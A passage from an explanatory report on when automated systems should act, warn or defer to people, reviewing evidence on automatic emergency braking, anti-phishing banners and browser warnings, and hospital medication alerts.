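Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, carried out the first US study of these systems based on police reports. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) gives the final results. Warning alone cut rear-end crashes by 27% and rear-end crashes with injuries by 20%. Warning combined with automatic braking cut them by 50% and 56%, respectively.

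Cicchino compared cars that had the optional system with cars of the same model that didn't. She counted only crashes in which the car hit the one in front, and adjusted for driver characteristics and where owners kept their cars. Three problems remain:

- Buyers chose the system. People who pay extra for safety equipment may drive more carefully, or may rely on it and drive less carefully.
- Nearly all the cars with the optional system also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead and may have prevented some of the crashes.
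- The two averages came from partly different makes. Honda and Fiat Chrysler cars counted only towards the warning figure, and Acura and Subaru cars only towards the braking figure.

There is some evidence against the first problem. Volvo fitted a low-speed braking system as standard, so its buyers hadn't chosen it as an extra. Those cars had 41% fewer rear-end crashes than similar luxury cars. The injury figure for warnings is less certain. It was only 6%, and not statistically significant, in an earlier version of the study, before Cicchino added another carmaker and more data.

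Her General Motors study deals with the third problem, because every model in it offered both versions. However, the versions used different sensors. The warning-only cars used a camera that had a range of 60 metres and worked only above 25 mph, while the braking cars used radar that had a range of about 110 metres and worked even at very low speeds. At 67 mph, the driver in the example would need a warning 101 metres before a stationary car, which only the braking cars could give. Some of the benefit credited to automatic braking may therefore come from better detection.

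In 2022, PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government, published a larger study of 12 million police-reported crashes from 13 states. Rear-end crashes fell by 49% with automatic braking and by 16% with warning alone (Krisher, 2022, *We could cut rear-enders in half if all our cars had automatic*). For pickup trucks, *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* (Cicchino, 2023) found a 34% cut with automatic braking. Warning alone made no clear difference to the total number of rear-end crashes, though it reduced those with injuries.

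The last column of the table is a calculation from the results. It compares cars that warn and brake with cars that only warn.

| Vehicles | Warning alone: all rear-end crashes (with injuries) | Warning and braking: all rear-end crashes (with injuries) | Further cut from braking, all rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five makes, then six (IIHS) | −27% (−20%) | −50% (−56%) | 32% |
| General Motors | −17% (−30%) | −43% (−64%) | 31% |
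| Carmaker and government study | −16% (−19%) | −49% (−53%) | 39% |
| Pickups | No clear change (−22%) | −34% (−34%) | 34% |

The studies differ on how much warnings help, but in each of them automatic braking prevents roughly another third of the crashes. The pattern is similar for reversing: Cicchino's General Motors paper cites a study in which a rear-view camera and a parking sensor that warns the driver together cut reversing crashes by 42%. Adding automatic braking increased the cut to 78%. The camera is an augmenting display, so this is a rare case where automation improved on a prompt and a display combined.

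PARTS has since updated its figures, but it gave no separate estimate for warnings because few newer cars have only a warning. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) again found 49% fewer rear-end crashes with automatic braking. The reduction rose from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models. In a November follow-up, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found reductions of 55% in crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 42% in crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

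PARTS had no record of how far each car travelled. It used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a measure of how much the car was on the road:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{striking}_{\text{with}} / \text{struck}_{\text{with}}}{\text{striking}_{\text{without}} / \text{struck}_{\text{without}}}$$

If cars without the system hit others as often as others hit them, and cars with it hit 51 others for every 100 times they are hit, the reduction is 49%. This assumes that the system doesn't change how often a car is hit from behind. A car that brakes suddenly might be hit more often, and the method would overstate the benefit. If it were hit 10% more often, a true reduction of 49% would appear as 54%. PARTS cites comparisons with actual mileage that support the assumption. Cicchino's first study, which used time insured instead, also found a reduction of about half.

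### Why large trucks look different

In large trucks, warnings did at least as well as automatic braking. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) describes Eric Teoh's analysis of about 2,000 crashes over more than 2 billion miles driven by trucks from 62 companies. Compared with trucks that had neither system, trucks with only a warning had 22% fewer crashes overall, and trucks with automatic braking had 12% fewer. They had 44% and 41% fewer rear-end crashes, respectively.

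The two systems did almost equally well on rear-end crashes, so most of the gap between 22% and 12% must come from other kinds of crash, which neither system targets. The gap may therefore reflect which trucks the companies chose to equip, or chance. The same reversal appeared in cars. In *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning Systems with and without Autonomous Emergency Braking*, Cicchino (2016) found that warning alone cut crashes of all types by 12% and braking cut them by 6%, though the 6% figure was not statistically significant. Braking did much better on rear-end crashes, cutting them by 39%, compared with 23% for warning alone.

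The near tie on rear-end crashes is harder to dismiss. Teoh suggested that it might reflect differences between truck and car drivers, or in how they drive, or that the companies used different versions of the systems. Truck drivers are professionals, and the fleets in the study used a video-based safety programme, so drivers may have had more reason to take a warning seriously. A loaded truck also takes longer to stop than a car, so an early warning helps more and last-second braking helps less. In the crashes that still happened, trucks with either system lost more than half their speed between the warning or automatic braking and the impact, so many of the warned drivers responded. A prompt may work almost as well as automation when the person responding is trained and alert, but one study of trucks isn't enough to separate that explanation from the others.

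### What braking and warnings cost

The main drawback of automation here is that cars sometimes brake for no reason. In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in the US because a software error in their front cameras could make them brake too early (Claims Journal, 2026). According to Consumer Reports, the company had received 376 reports by late April, including four injuries and four crashes in which another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind. An investigation of about 3 million Hondas had gathered 2,876 complaints by April 2024, along with reports of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related (Carrier Management, 2024).

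Both cases come to about one complaint per 1,000 vehicles. The true rate of false braking is probably higher, since many drivers won't report a sudden jolt that causes no damage, though some complaints may be mistaken. The "phantom braking" of Teslas is a partly separate matter, because NHTSA's investigation of it concerned adaptive cruise control and Autopilot, which control speed continuously. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) opened that investigation with 354 complaints about 416,000 cars and no crashes. NHTSA closed it without any action by Tesla.

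Automatic braking seems to prevent far more crashes than false braking causes. General Motors cars without a warning or braking system hit the vehicle in front about 5.9 times per 1,000 insured years. If Honda's system prevented 43% of such crashes, as General Motors' did, 3 million cars would have about 7,600 fewer a year. Even if the 47 reported crashes were only 1% of those caused by false braking, the total would be 4,700 over several years. This estimate is rough because it applies one maker's results to another's cars, but only a large error would reverse the conclusion.

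Unlike the calendar invitations in the LookOut example, automatic braking also affects outsiders, mostly for the better. In the General Motors study, crashes that injured people in other vehicles fell by 68% with automatic braking and 32% with warning alone. But false braking shifts some risk onto the driver behind, who can't choose whether the car ahead has the system.

Both designs also miss dangers, and the fallback doesn't help when the warning and the brakes depend on the same sensors. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) reports that systems with both functions cut crashes into other passenger vehicles by 53%, compared with 38% for medium and heavy trucks and 41% for motorcycles. In track tests of five cars, the warning sounded in about 9 out of 10 approaches to a standard dummy car and about 7 out of 10 to a dummy motorcycle.

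Drivers keep some control, but they have little time to use it. Many systems stop braking if the driver steers or presses the accelerator firmly. In the earlier example, though, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to override a false activation has already slowed from 45 mph to 18 mph, and the car behind may have hit them. Drivers can intervene more usefully before the braking starts, because responding to the warning can make automatic braking unnecessary.

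Drivers can also switch some warnings off. The crash studies count a car as having the system if it left the factory with one, and PARTS had no data on whether the system was on at the time of the crash. If a fifth of drivers had switched their warnings off, a measured cut of 16% in crashes would mean a cut of 20% for those who left them on. Some of braking's advantage could therefore come from drivers switching off warnings more often than braking. The lower figure is still the relevant one for a designer choosing between the two, because annoying drivers into switching a warning off is a flaw in its design.

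### The US rule on automatic braking

Nearly all new US cars have automatic braking because 20 carmakers promised it in 2016. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now met the last target, for heavier vehicles such as large pickups. The promise set a low standard, since a system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both.

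The federal rule that NHTSA issued in May 2024 is much stricter. It requires cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and apply the brakes at up to 90 mph. In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), a carmakers' trade group, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Despite the title, the extension is not final, and the proposal is open for 60 days of public comment. The agency said that 2025 models still struggled to avoid collisions at high speed and in low light. It also asked for data on false braking, which could become more common if carmakers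 meet a stricter standard by making the same detectors more sensitive.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary, noting that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. This also limits the harm from the delay, because most buyers would miss only the improvement from today's systems to the required ones, which is likely smaller than the 49% difference between cars with automatic braking and cars without it.

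### Why the case for braking doesn't carry over to every task

Asking the user a question is useful if the answer arrives in time and adds information the system lacks. When a crash is imminent, the answer usually does neither. LookOut lacked information about what its user wanted, but almost no driver wants to hit the car ahead. The only uncertainty is about the road, and the driver may need more time to check it than remains before the crash. A driver who hasn't reacted has probably not seen the danger, so the car brakes if the driver doesn't respond, whereas LookOut treated a lack of response as a refusal.

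Even when the goal is clear, as it is with avoiding pedestrians, the car still has to detect the person in time and stop. The November PARTS study found that automatic braking for pedestrians and other people outside vehicles cut crashes with them by only 8.5%.

Results are also modest for lane-keeping, where the driver's goal is less certain. In the same study, lane departure warnings had no significant effect on crashes in which a single car left the road, and adding automatic steering cut these crashes by about 5%. One possible reason is that drivers often cross a line on purpose, for example to pass a cyclist, so designers have to keep the steering gentle enough for the driver to resist. Other causes, such as worn road markings, could matter as much.

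An assistant about to reply to a meeting request doesn't face the short deadline of emergency braking, and the right action isn't obvious. Some users would want to accept and others to decline, and better sensors wouldn't help the assistant determine which a given user prefers. It can usually leave the request unanswered for an hour with little harm, so it has time to ask.

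## Phishing protection: blocking, warning, sorting and labelling

Phishing messages and websites imitate a trusted party, such as a bank or an employer, to steal passwords or money. As with an imminent car crash, the user's goal is usually clear, because almost nobody wants to give a thief their password. It is harder to tell whether a message is genuine. Unlike a crash, an email can usually wait while someone checks it, so mail systems have time to use all of the patterns, and many use several on the same message.

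Suppose someone sends a nurse an email offering a voucher for the hospital cafeteria, with a link to a copy of the hospital's login page. The hospital's mail server first checks whether the sending server has permission to use the address in the "From" line, and a classifier estimates how likely the email is to be phishing. If the evidence is strong, the server rejects the email and the nurse never sees it (automating). If the evidence is weaker, the server can put the email in the spam folder (organising) or deliver it under a warning banner (annotating). If the nurse clicks the link, the browser checks the page's address against a list of known phishing sites. If it finds a match, it covers the page with a warning and waits for the nurse to leave or continue (prompting).

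This design combines both kinds. Depending on its confidence, the filter rejects, sorts or labels an email, and the browser warning is a fallback for emails that get past all three.

### The same email with different defences

Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025), in *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, tested these defences with a fake voucher email at a large German university hospital. They divided 7,044 staff accounts at random into 12 groups of 587. One group had no protection, and 16.5% of them typed something into the fake login page and clicked "Login". Each of the other 11 groups had one defence. The last column of the table is calculated from the results.

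| Defence | Pattern | Cut in login attempts | Login attempts per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 165 |
| Phishing banner, with the sender's name replaced by "untrustworthy sender address" | Annotate | 94% | 10 |
| Spam folder | Organise | 90% | 17 |
| Plain-text phishing banner | Annotate | 80% | 33 |
| Disabled link, so staff had to copy the address by hand | Automate, with a way round it | 61% | 64 |
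| Banner saying the email came from outside the hospital | Annotate | 53% | 78 |
| Full-page browser warning after the click | Prompt | 44% | 92 |
| "[EXTERNAL]" in the subject line | Annotate | 17% (not significant) | 137 |

The gentlest designs did best, which is the opposite of the result for cars. One likely reason is that the banner appears while people are still deciding whether to trust the email, whereas the browser warning appears only to those who have already decided to click. The browser warning's effect also came almost entirely from support staff, such as kitchen and technical workers. The warning made no clear difference for doctors, nurses or administrators, though these groups were small.

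The "[EXTERNAL]" tag did badly for a different reason. Mail systems put it on all email from outside the organization, nearly all of it harmless, so readers learn very little from it. The phishing banners appear only when a detector has found something wrong with the email.

In this test the detector was always right, because the researchers attached the banners to emails they knew were fake. They did not track false alarms, and they expect banners to work less well in practice, once staff have seen some on genuine mail.

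Even the best banner leaves a serious risk, because an attacker may need only one password. If 100 staff get the email under that banner and each has a 1% chance of trying to log in, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. This is the main argument for rejecting phishing at the server, before anyone can click on it.

Rejection also has to be quick. In an earlier simulation without defences at the same hospital, 6.5% of staff tried to log in within the first 12 hours. At that rate, 69 delivered emails give a 99% chance of at least one attempt. The risk rose again on the next working day and mostly faded after the third. A filter that detects an attack a few hours late can therefore still prevent many of the losses by removing the email from inboxes.

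### How sure a filter should be before it rejects an email

A filter may wrongly block an important email, such as a patient's referral. If the server refuses the email during delivery, the sender normally gets a failure notice and can try another route. If the server accepts the email and then deletes it, neither the sender nor the recipient knows it was lost. As a compromise, the system can quarantine the email, holding it outside the inbox for a limited time so that the user or an administrator can release it. A mistake then only delays the email, provided someone checks the quarantine before the time runs out.

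Filters need very low false alarm rates because phishing is rare. Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019), in *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, cite an estimate that 1 email in 2,000 is phishing, and a website detector that wrongly flagged at least 1.35% of harmless sites. At those rates, an email filter would stop about 27 genuine emails for every phishing email, even if it caught all the phishing. For the two numbers to be equal, its false alarm rate would have to be about 0.05%.

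How sure the filter should be also depends on what happens to the emails it lets through. Let $M$ be the harm from losing a genuine email, $L$ the harm from a stolen password, and $r$ the share of recipients who would give up their password if the email arrived. By the same reasoning as for LookOut, rejecting is the better choice when the probability of phishing $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{M}{M + rL}$$

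Suppose a stolen password does 100 times as much harm as a lost email. At the hospital, $r$ was 16.5% with no defence, so the filter should reject any email with more than about a 6% chance of being phishing. The best banner reduces $r$ to 1%, which raises the threshold to 50%, so the filter needs to reject fewer emails. If quarantine reduces the harm from a mistake to a tenth of $M$, the filter should quarantine emails above about 9% instead of delivering them with the banner.

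The ratio of 100 is invented, and a stolen password in a hospital could do far more harm than it implies. The calculation also treats a banner on a genuine email as harmless, although the banner would lead some recipients to ignore the email. Both simplifications make the thresholds too high.

### Why users override some browser warnings and not others

Chrome and Firefox check addresses against Google's Safe Browsing list of dangerous sites. Akhawe and Felt explain in *Alice in Warningland* (2013) that the browsers warn users instead of blocking these sites because the list occasionally includes a harmless one. When an attack is certain, the browser shows an error page that users can't get past.

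Akhawe and Felt measured how users responded to 25 million real security warnings in May and June 2013, after laboratory studies had suggested that most people ignore them. The table shows how often users overrode phishing warnings, malware (harmful software) warnings and connection warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the right site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
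|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

(The Firefox figure for connection warnings comes from only about 11,000 warnings, shown to people testing an early version.)

False alarms probably explain much of the difference between the kinds of warning. Nearly every phishing and malware warning was correct, but a badly configured website can trigger a connection warning without any attack. An earlier study found this happened on 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites. Many people who overrode connection warnings may therefore have been right to do so.

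Chrome users also showed signs of fatigue with warnings. They overrode the most common type of connection warning 82% of the time, compared with 57% for warnings about expired certificates, which appeared about a third as often. About half of the overrides came within 1.7 seconds for the common type and 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

Part of the gap between the browsers comes from how they handled repeat visits. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning every time. Someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times has overridden one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) but nine of ten in Chrome (90%). The number of clicks needed to override a warning seems to matter less. Chrome's phishing warning took two clicks to override and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users overrode theirs twice as often.

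Google then redesigned Chrome's connection warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes a version with simpler text, a bright blue button for going back, and a link for continuing that appeared only after users clicked "Advanced". In a month-long experiment, the share of warnings that users obeyed rose from 31% to 58%. With the new text in the old layout, the share was only 32%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the layout. After the general release, the share rose from 37% to 62%.

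Users obeyed the new warning more often but didn't understand the threat much better. In a survey, people chose whether ignoring the warning could lead to malware on their computer or a hacker reading their email. Only 49% correctly chose the hacker with the new text, no better than guessing, and 38% did with the old text. Felt and colleagues had wanted users to understand the warning, and treated obedience as the second-best goal. The researchers also couldn't tell which warnings were about real attacks. A prominent button probably turns people away from harmless sites too, so the rise in obedience overstates the gain in safety.

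### Whether changing a warning's appearance restores attention

Four months after the release, Chrome users still obeyed 61% of connection warnings. Most users saw no more than one a month, so they had little chance to develop approval fatigue. People who see several warnings a day respond differently.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured the change in two experiments. In the first, 15 people in a brain scanner looked at pictures of 40 security warnings four times a day for five days while a camera tracked their eyes. Activity in visual areas of the brain fell each time a warning reappeared and only partly recovered overnight, so it declined over the week. Participants' eyes came to rest on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the last.

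Half of the warnings changed their appearance each time, with a new symbol, a red background, or an animation that made them jiggle or grow. Attention to these fell more slowly.

The second experiment measured behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students installed apps on their own phones from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had been told to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and had passed a quiz on these. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

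At the start, students in both groups refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design refused 55%, and those who saw changing designs refused 76%. Changing the appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

These students knew exactly which requests to refuse, so confusion can't explain much of the decline. Some of them may have stopped reading, and others may have noticed that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. A new design helps with the first problem but not the second. The experiment also tested app permissions instead of phishing warnings, and most people see phishing warnings less often.

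### Putting the warning at the link

A banner at the top of an email doesn't show which link is dangerous. Petelka, Zou and Schaub put the warning next to the link, along with the link's real address. They recruited 701 people online to report whether the links in ten emails worked, but didn't tell them that three of the emails contained phishing links.

Participants clicked 77% of the phishing links when there was no warning, 44% with a banner, and 30% to 34% with a warning at the link. The strictest version was an approval prompt, because it disabled the original link and participants who wanted to continue had to click the real address inside the warning. With this version, they clicked 9% of the phishing links when the warning appeared as they pointed at the link, and 16% when it was visible from the start.

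A full-page browser warning reduced visits to phishing sites to 12%, a cut of 85%, compared with a cut of 43% for the banner. In the hospital study, the browser warning did much worse than the banner. The task may explain the difference. A participant who has to report whether a link works can stop at a full-page warning, because it shows that the link is blocked, but a banner doesn't show whether the link works. The studies also measured different outcomes, since the hospital study counted login attempts instead of clicks. Neither study shows whether banners or browser warnings work better in ordinary use.

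The benefit of disabling the link is more certain, because the same experiment compared otherwise identical warnings with the link disabled and enabled. Petelka and colleagues never showed a warning on a harmless link, so the drawbacks are less clear. Disabling the link also can't stop people who know the risk and go ahead anyway. Of the 23 participants who reported clicking a phishing link, five said they were curious about where it went, and six said they had realised it was dangerous.

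A delay is another way to slow users down. *Restricting the Link* (Petelka, Berens and colleagues, 2025) examined forcing users to click inside the warning and briefly disabling the link. According to *Anti-Phishing Warnings in Email Inboxes*, a summary of the research project, a short delay can also make a warning more effective.

### Why training does less than a label

Many employers also send staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on more than 19,500 employees at a large US healthcare organisation, using ten different fake emails over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to none. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. Failure rates also showed no clear relationship to how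 recently employees had completed their annual security course.

More than half of the visits to training pages ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed the training in fewer than 24% of visits. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later fake email, but they may already have been more careful.

The choice of fake email mattered far more than the training. Some emails fooled 1% or 2% of employees, and others about 30%. If an employer sends fakes that are easier to spot later in the year, fewer employees will fall for them, and the employer may credit the training unless it has an untrained group for comparison.

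The hospital's banners cut login attempts by 80% or more. The two studies measured different outcomes, so their figures aren't directly comparable. A banner appears on the suspicious email itself, so the reader doesn't have to remember a lesson from months before. However, it can help only with emails the detector flags, and training is meant to cover the rest.

### Who can overrule each defence

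- **Rejection by the server:** The nurse can't overrule this, because the email never arrives. The hospital's administrators can put a sender on a list of exceptions, as they did to let the researchers' fake emails through. With a personal account, the mail provider usually makes the decision.
- **Quarantine:** The employer typically decides whether staff can release emails themselves or have to ask an administrator.
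- **Spam folder and banner:** The nurse can open the email or ignore the banner, unless the employer has added other restrictions.
- **Browser warning:** The nurse can usually continue to the site, but the browser's maker can remove that option. In 2013, users had no way past 20% of Chrome's connection warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's. Chrome came with a list of sites, including PayPal and Twitter, for which it didn't allow an override. An employer that manages the browser can also remove the option.

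The nurse's override puts patients at risk because a stolen password could expose their records, so the hospital has good reason to control the release of the most suspicious emails. But an administrator who examines the link usually doesn't know whether the nurse was expecting a voucher from the cafeteria. If the release request includes the nurse's reason for expecting the email, the administrator can consider that reason along with the link.

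## Medication alerts in hospitals

Hospitals mostly use software to warn doctors about risky drug orders and let them decide, because wrongly blocking an order may leave a patient without treatment. Doctors override most of the warnings.

### How the software checks an order

When a doctor enters a drug in the electronic order form, a program compares the order with the patient's record and a database of rules. It checks whether the drug interacts with others the patient takes and whether the patient has a recorded allergy to it. It also checks whether the dose is safe for the patient's kidney function, because weak kidneys clear many drugs slowly and a normal dose can build up to a harmful level. If a rule matches, an alert window interrupts the doctor, who changes the order, cancels it or overrides the alert, often by picking a reason from a list.

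Suppose a doctor prescribes candesartan, a blood pressure drug, to a patient who already takes the diuretic spironolactone. Both drugs can raise blood potassium, which can disturb the heartbeat. The program finds the pair in its database and warns the doctor.

Hospitals can often adjust the checks. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) studied Meona, a system common in Germany that has 19 kinds of check. Erlangen University Hospital let four of them interrupt doctors, made three visible only when a doctor clicked a button, and switched off the other twelve. Even so, the study's 160 patients had 1,799 alerts, with a median of nine per patient.

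### Why most alerts don't apply to the patient

Pharmacists at Erlangen examined 647 of these alerts, including all 609 that Meona rated severe. They judged 83% of the 647 medically correct, but only 16% both correct and relevant to the patient. The warning about candesartan and spironolactone, for example, is correct in general, but the pharmacists counted it as irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. Some of the incorrect alerts warned about potassium in products that contain very little of it.

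Most of these false alarms occur because the rule checks for a pair of drugs but not the patient's test results, and others occur because of timing. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 highest-severity alerts at a large teaching hospital. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner produced half of them. The software also compared drugs over too long a period, so a patient who had switched from one drug to another could appear to be taking both.

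The alerts also missed a lot. Of the 244 changes that Erlangen's ward pharmacists recommended, 158 had nothing to do with an alert.

### What a high override rate means

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) found an average override rate of 90% for interaction alerts alone. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reported a rate of 80%.

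Researchers check whether doctors were right to override alerts by having pharmacists or other doctors compare a sample of overrides with the patients' charts and published guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, these experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The table shows one of these studies, of outpatients from 2009 to 2011. The last column is calculated from the other two.

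| Alert about | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |
| Interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but their allergy overrides were usually appropriate and their kidney overrides usually were not. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) reports the same contrast in a study of nearly 340,000 overrides for hospital inpatients. But in one intensive care study, reviewers judged 88% of kidney overrides appropriate.

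The verdicts also depend on the reviewers' criteria. For interaction alerts, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, judged 68% of overrides in primary care appropriate, while the reviewers in the table's study accepted only 12%. The two studies covered the same three years and shared a researcher. Reviewers within a study usually agree closely, which shows that they apply their criteria consistently but not that the criteria are right. Clinicians often give "will monitor" as a reason for an override, one of the most common, but it is a good reason only if someone then monitors the patient.

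All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked for injuries from drugs found more of them after inappropriate overrides. This doesn't show that the alerts make patients safer overall. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. It found that interaction alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce deaths or the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a real benefit.

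### Interrupting only for the worst risks

The most common remedy is to rank alerts by severity. InformationWeek's *Medication Alert Fatigue Is Curable* describes a three-tier hybrid scheme that chooses the design pattern according to how serious the risk is. The software blocks the most dangerous combinations until the doctor cancels one of the drugs, requires a reason for overriding moderately serious alerts, and shows the rest without interrupting the doctor.

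Good evidence supports showing fewer alerts. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, where software that warned only about high-risk drug interactions reduced the number of high-risk combinations patients received by 12%. AMIA's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025), guidance from a US association for medical informatics, also recommends limiting interaction alerts to severe risks.

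However, severity measures how bad the harm would be, not how likely it is for a particular patient. At the teaching hospital, doctors overrode 88% of the alerts in the highest category. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. A rule that also checked the patient's latest potassium level would remove many of the false alarms about candesartan and spironolactone. It could still miss a patient whose potassium rises a week later, so the software might instead add a reminder to the order to repeat the blood test.

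### Notes beside the order

Such notes are annotations, which take little of the doctor's time but work only if the doctor reads them. How often doctors do so is unclear. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that alerts improved prescribing in almost all of them, but most of the alerts it covered were interruptions.

Hospitals can also send the alerts to a pharmacist, who contacts the doctor about the important ones. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* cites a study in which filtering by pharmacists raised the share of correct alerts from 20% to 71%. Pharmacists may also weigh borderline cases more carefully. *Implementing prescriber-pharmacist collaboration to improve evidence-based medication prescribing* tested non-interruptive notices about blood thinner doses. Pharmacists changed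 17% of orders when the patient's test results were close to the cut-off for a different dose and 28% when the results were further away, while prescribers changed about the same share in both cases. Overall, the study found no significant difference between notifying pharmacists and notifying prescribers, and pharmacists' time costs money.

### Changing the default dose or drug

A default is a suggested drug, dose or duration already filled in on the order form, much like LookOut's draft appointment. It stands unless the doctor changes it before signing. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* describes forms that hospitals filled in with three, five or seven days of opioid painkillers. A hurried doctor who leaves the default unchanged prescribes a short course without having to read a warning.

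The danger is automation bias. If the software adjusts a dose for kidney function using an old blood test, the doctor may approve the wrong dose without noticing, and no alert will appear to prompt a second look.

Evidence on defaults for doses is mostly indirect. In *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2025) reviewed attempts to reduce unnecessary tests and treatments in primary care. Prepared sets and lists of orders succeeded in 5 of 13 studies, and alerts succeeded in 12 of 28. These proportions are similar, but they don't measure the size of the effects.

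One system showed doctors the right dose and interval for the patient's kidney function as they entered the order. *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* reports that only 15% of its 97,151 alerts led to a change, yet the share of orders with an appropriate dose rose from 54% to 67%, and the share given at appropriate intervals rose from 35% to 59%. A system can therefore improve prescribing even when most of its alerts lead to no change.

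### A trial of blocking the order

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a much more forceful design for prescriptions that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions proven to matter, so it was a promising candidate for a block.

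The trial began in August 2006 at two hospitals in Philadelphia. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. In one group, anyone who ordered the second drug while the first was active, or ordered both together, saw a window with a message that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the prescriber could get past the window by entering on the order that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist. The control group had the hospitals' usual safeguard, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination.

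The researchers counted a response as successful if the prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Responses were successful for 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the blocked group and 20 of 148 (14%) in the control group. Nearly all the repeated orders were for warfarin.

After six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because four patients in the blocked group had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. None of them came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, but the delays lasted up to three days. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that Strom thought the prescribers had probably been distracted partway through and never phoned the pharmacist.

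The board was originally so confident in the block that it worried withholding the block from the control group might be unethical, and it allowed the trial only if someone monitored patients for harm. Without that monitoring, the hospitals might not have noticed the delays.

The block prevented about 85 more orders than the control group's rate would predict, or about 21 for each delay. It is unclear whether this benefit justified the delays, because the main measure did not distinguish dangerous orders from necessary ones. If a prescriber forgot to phone about an antibiotic the patient needed, this counted as a success. The comparison may also be unfair to the pharmacists, who may sometimes have needed more than ten minutes to notice an order and phone.

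In an editorial about the trial, the physician David Bates argued that patients who needed the antibiotic were at greater risk from the delay than from the drug combination. If delaying a necessary order does more harm than allowing a dangerous one, then by the formula for rejecting emails, blocking is worthwhile only when more than half of the blocked orders are dangerous. Strom would reserve such blocks for cases with no alternative, such as an order to give a pregnant patient isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects.

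A less risky design could send the blocked order straight to a pharmacist, who would have to approve or reject it within a set time. Treatment would then no longer depend on a busy doctor remembering to make a phone call. But the trial did not test this design, and it would work only if a pharmacist was always available.

### Using machine learning to reduce alerts

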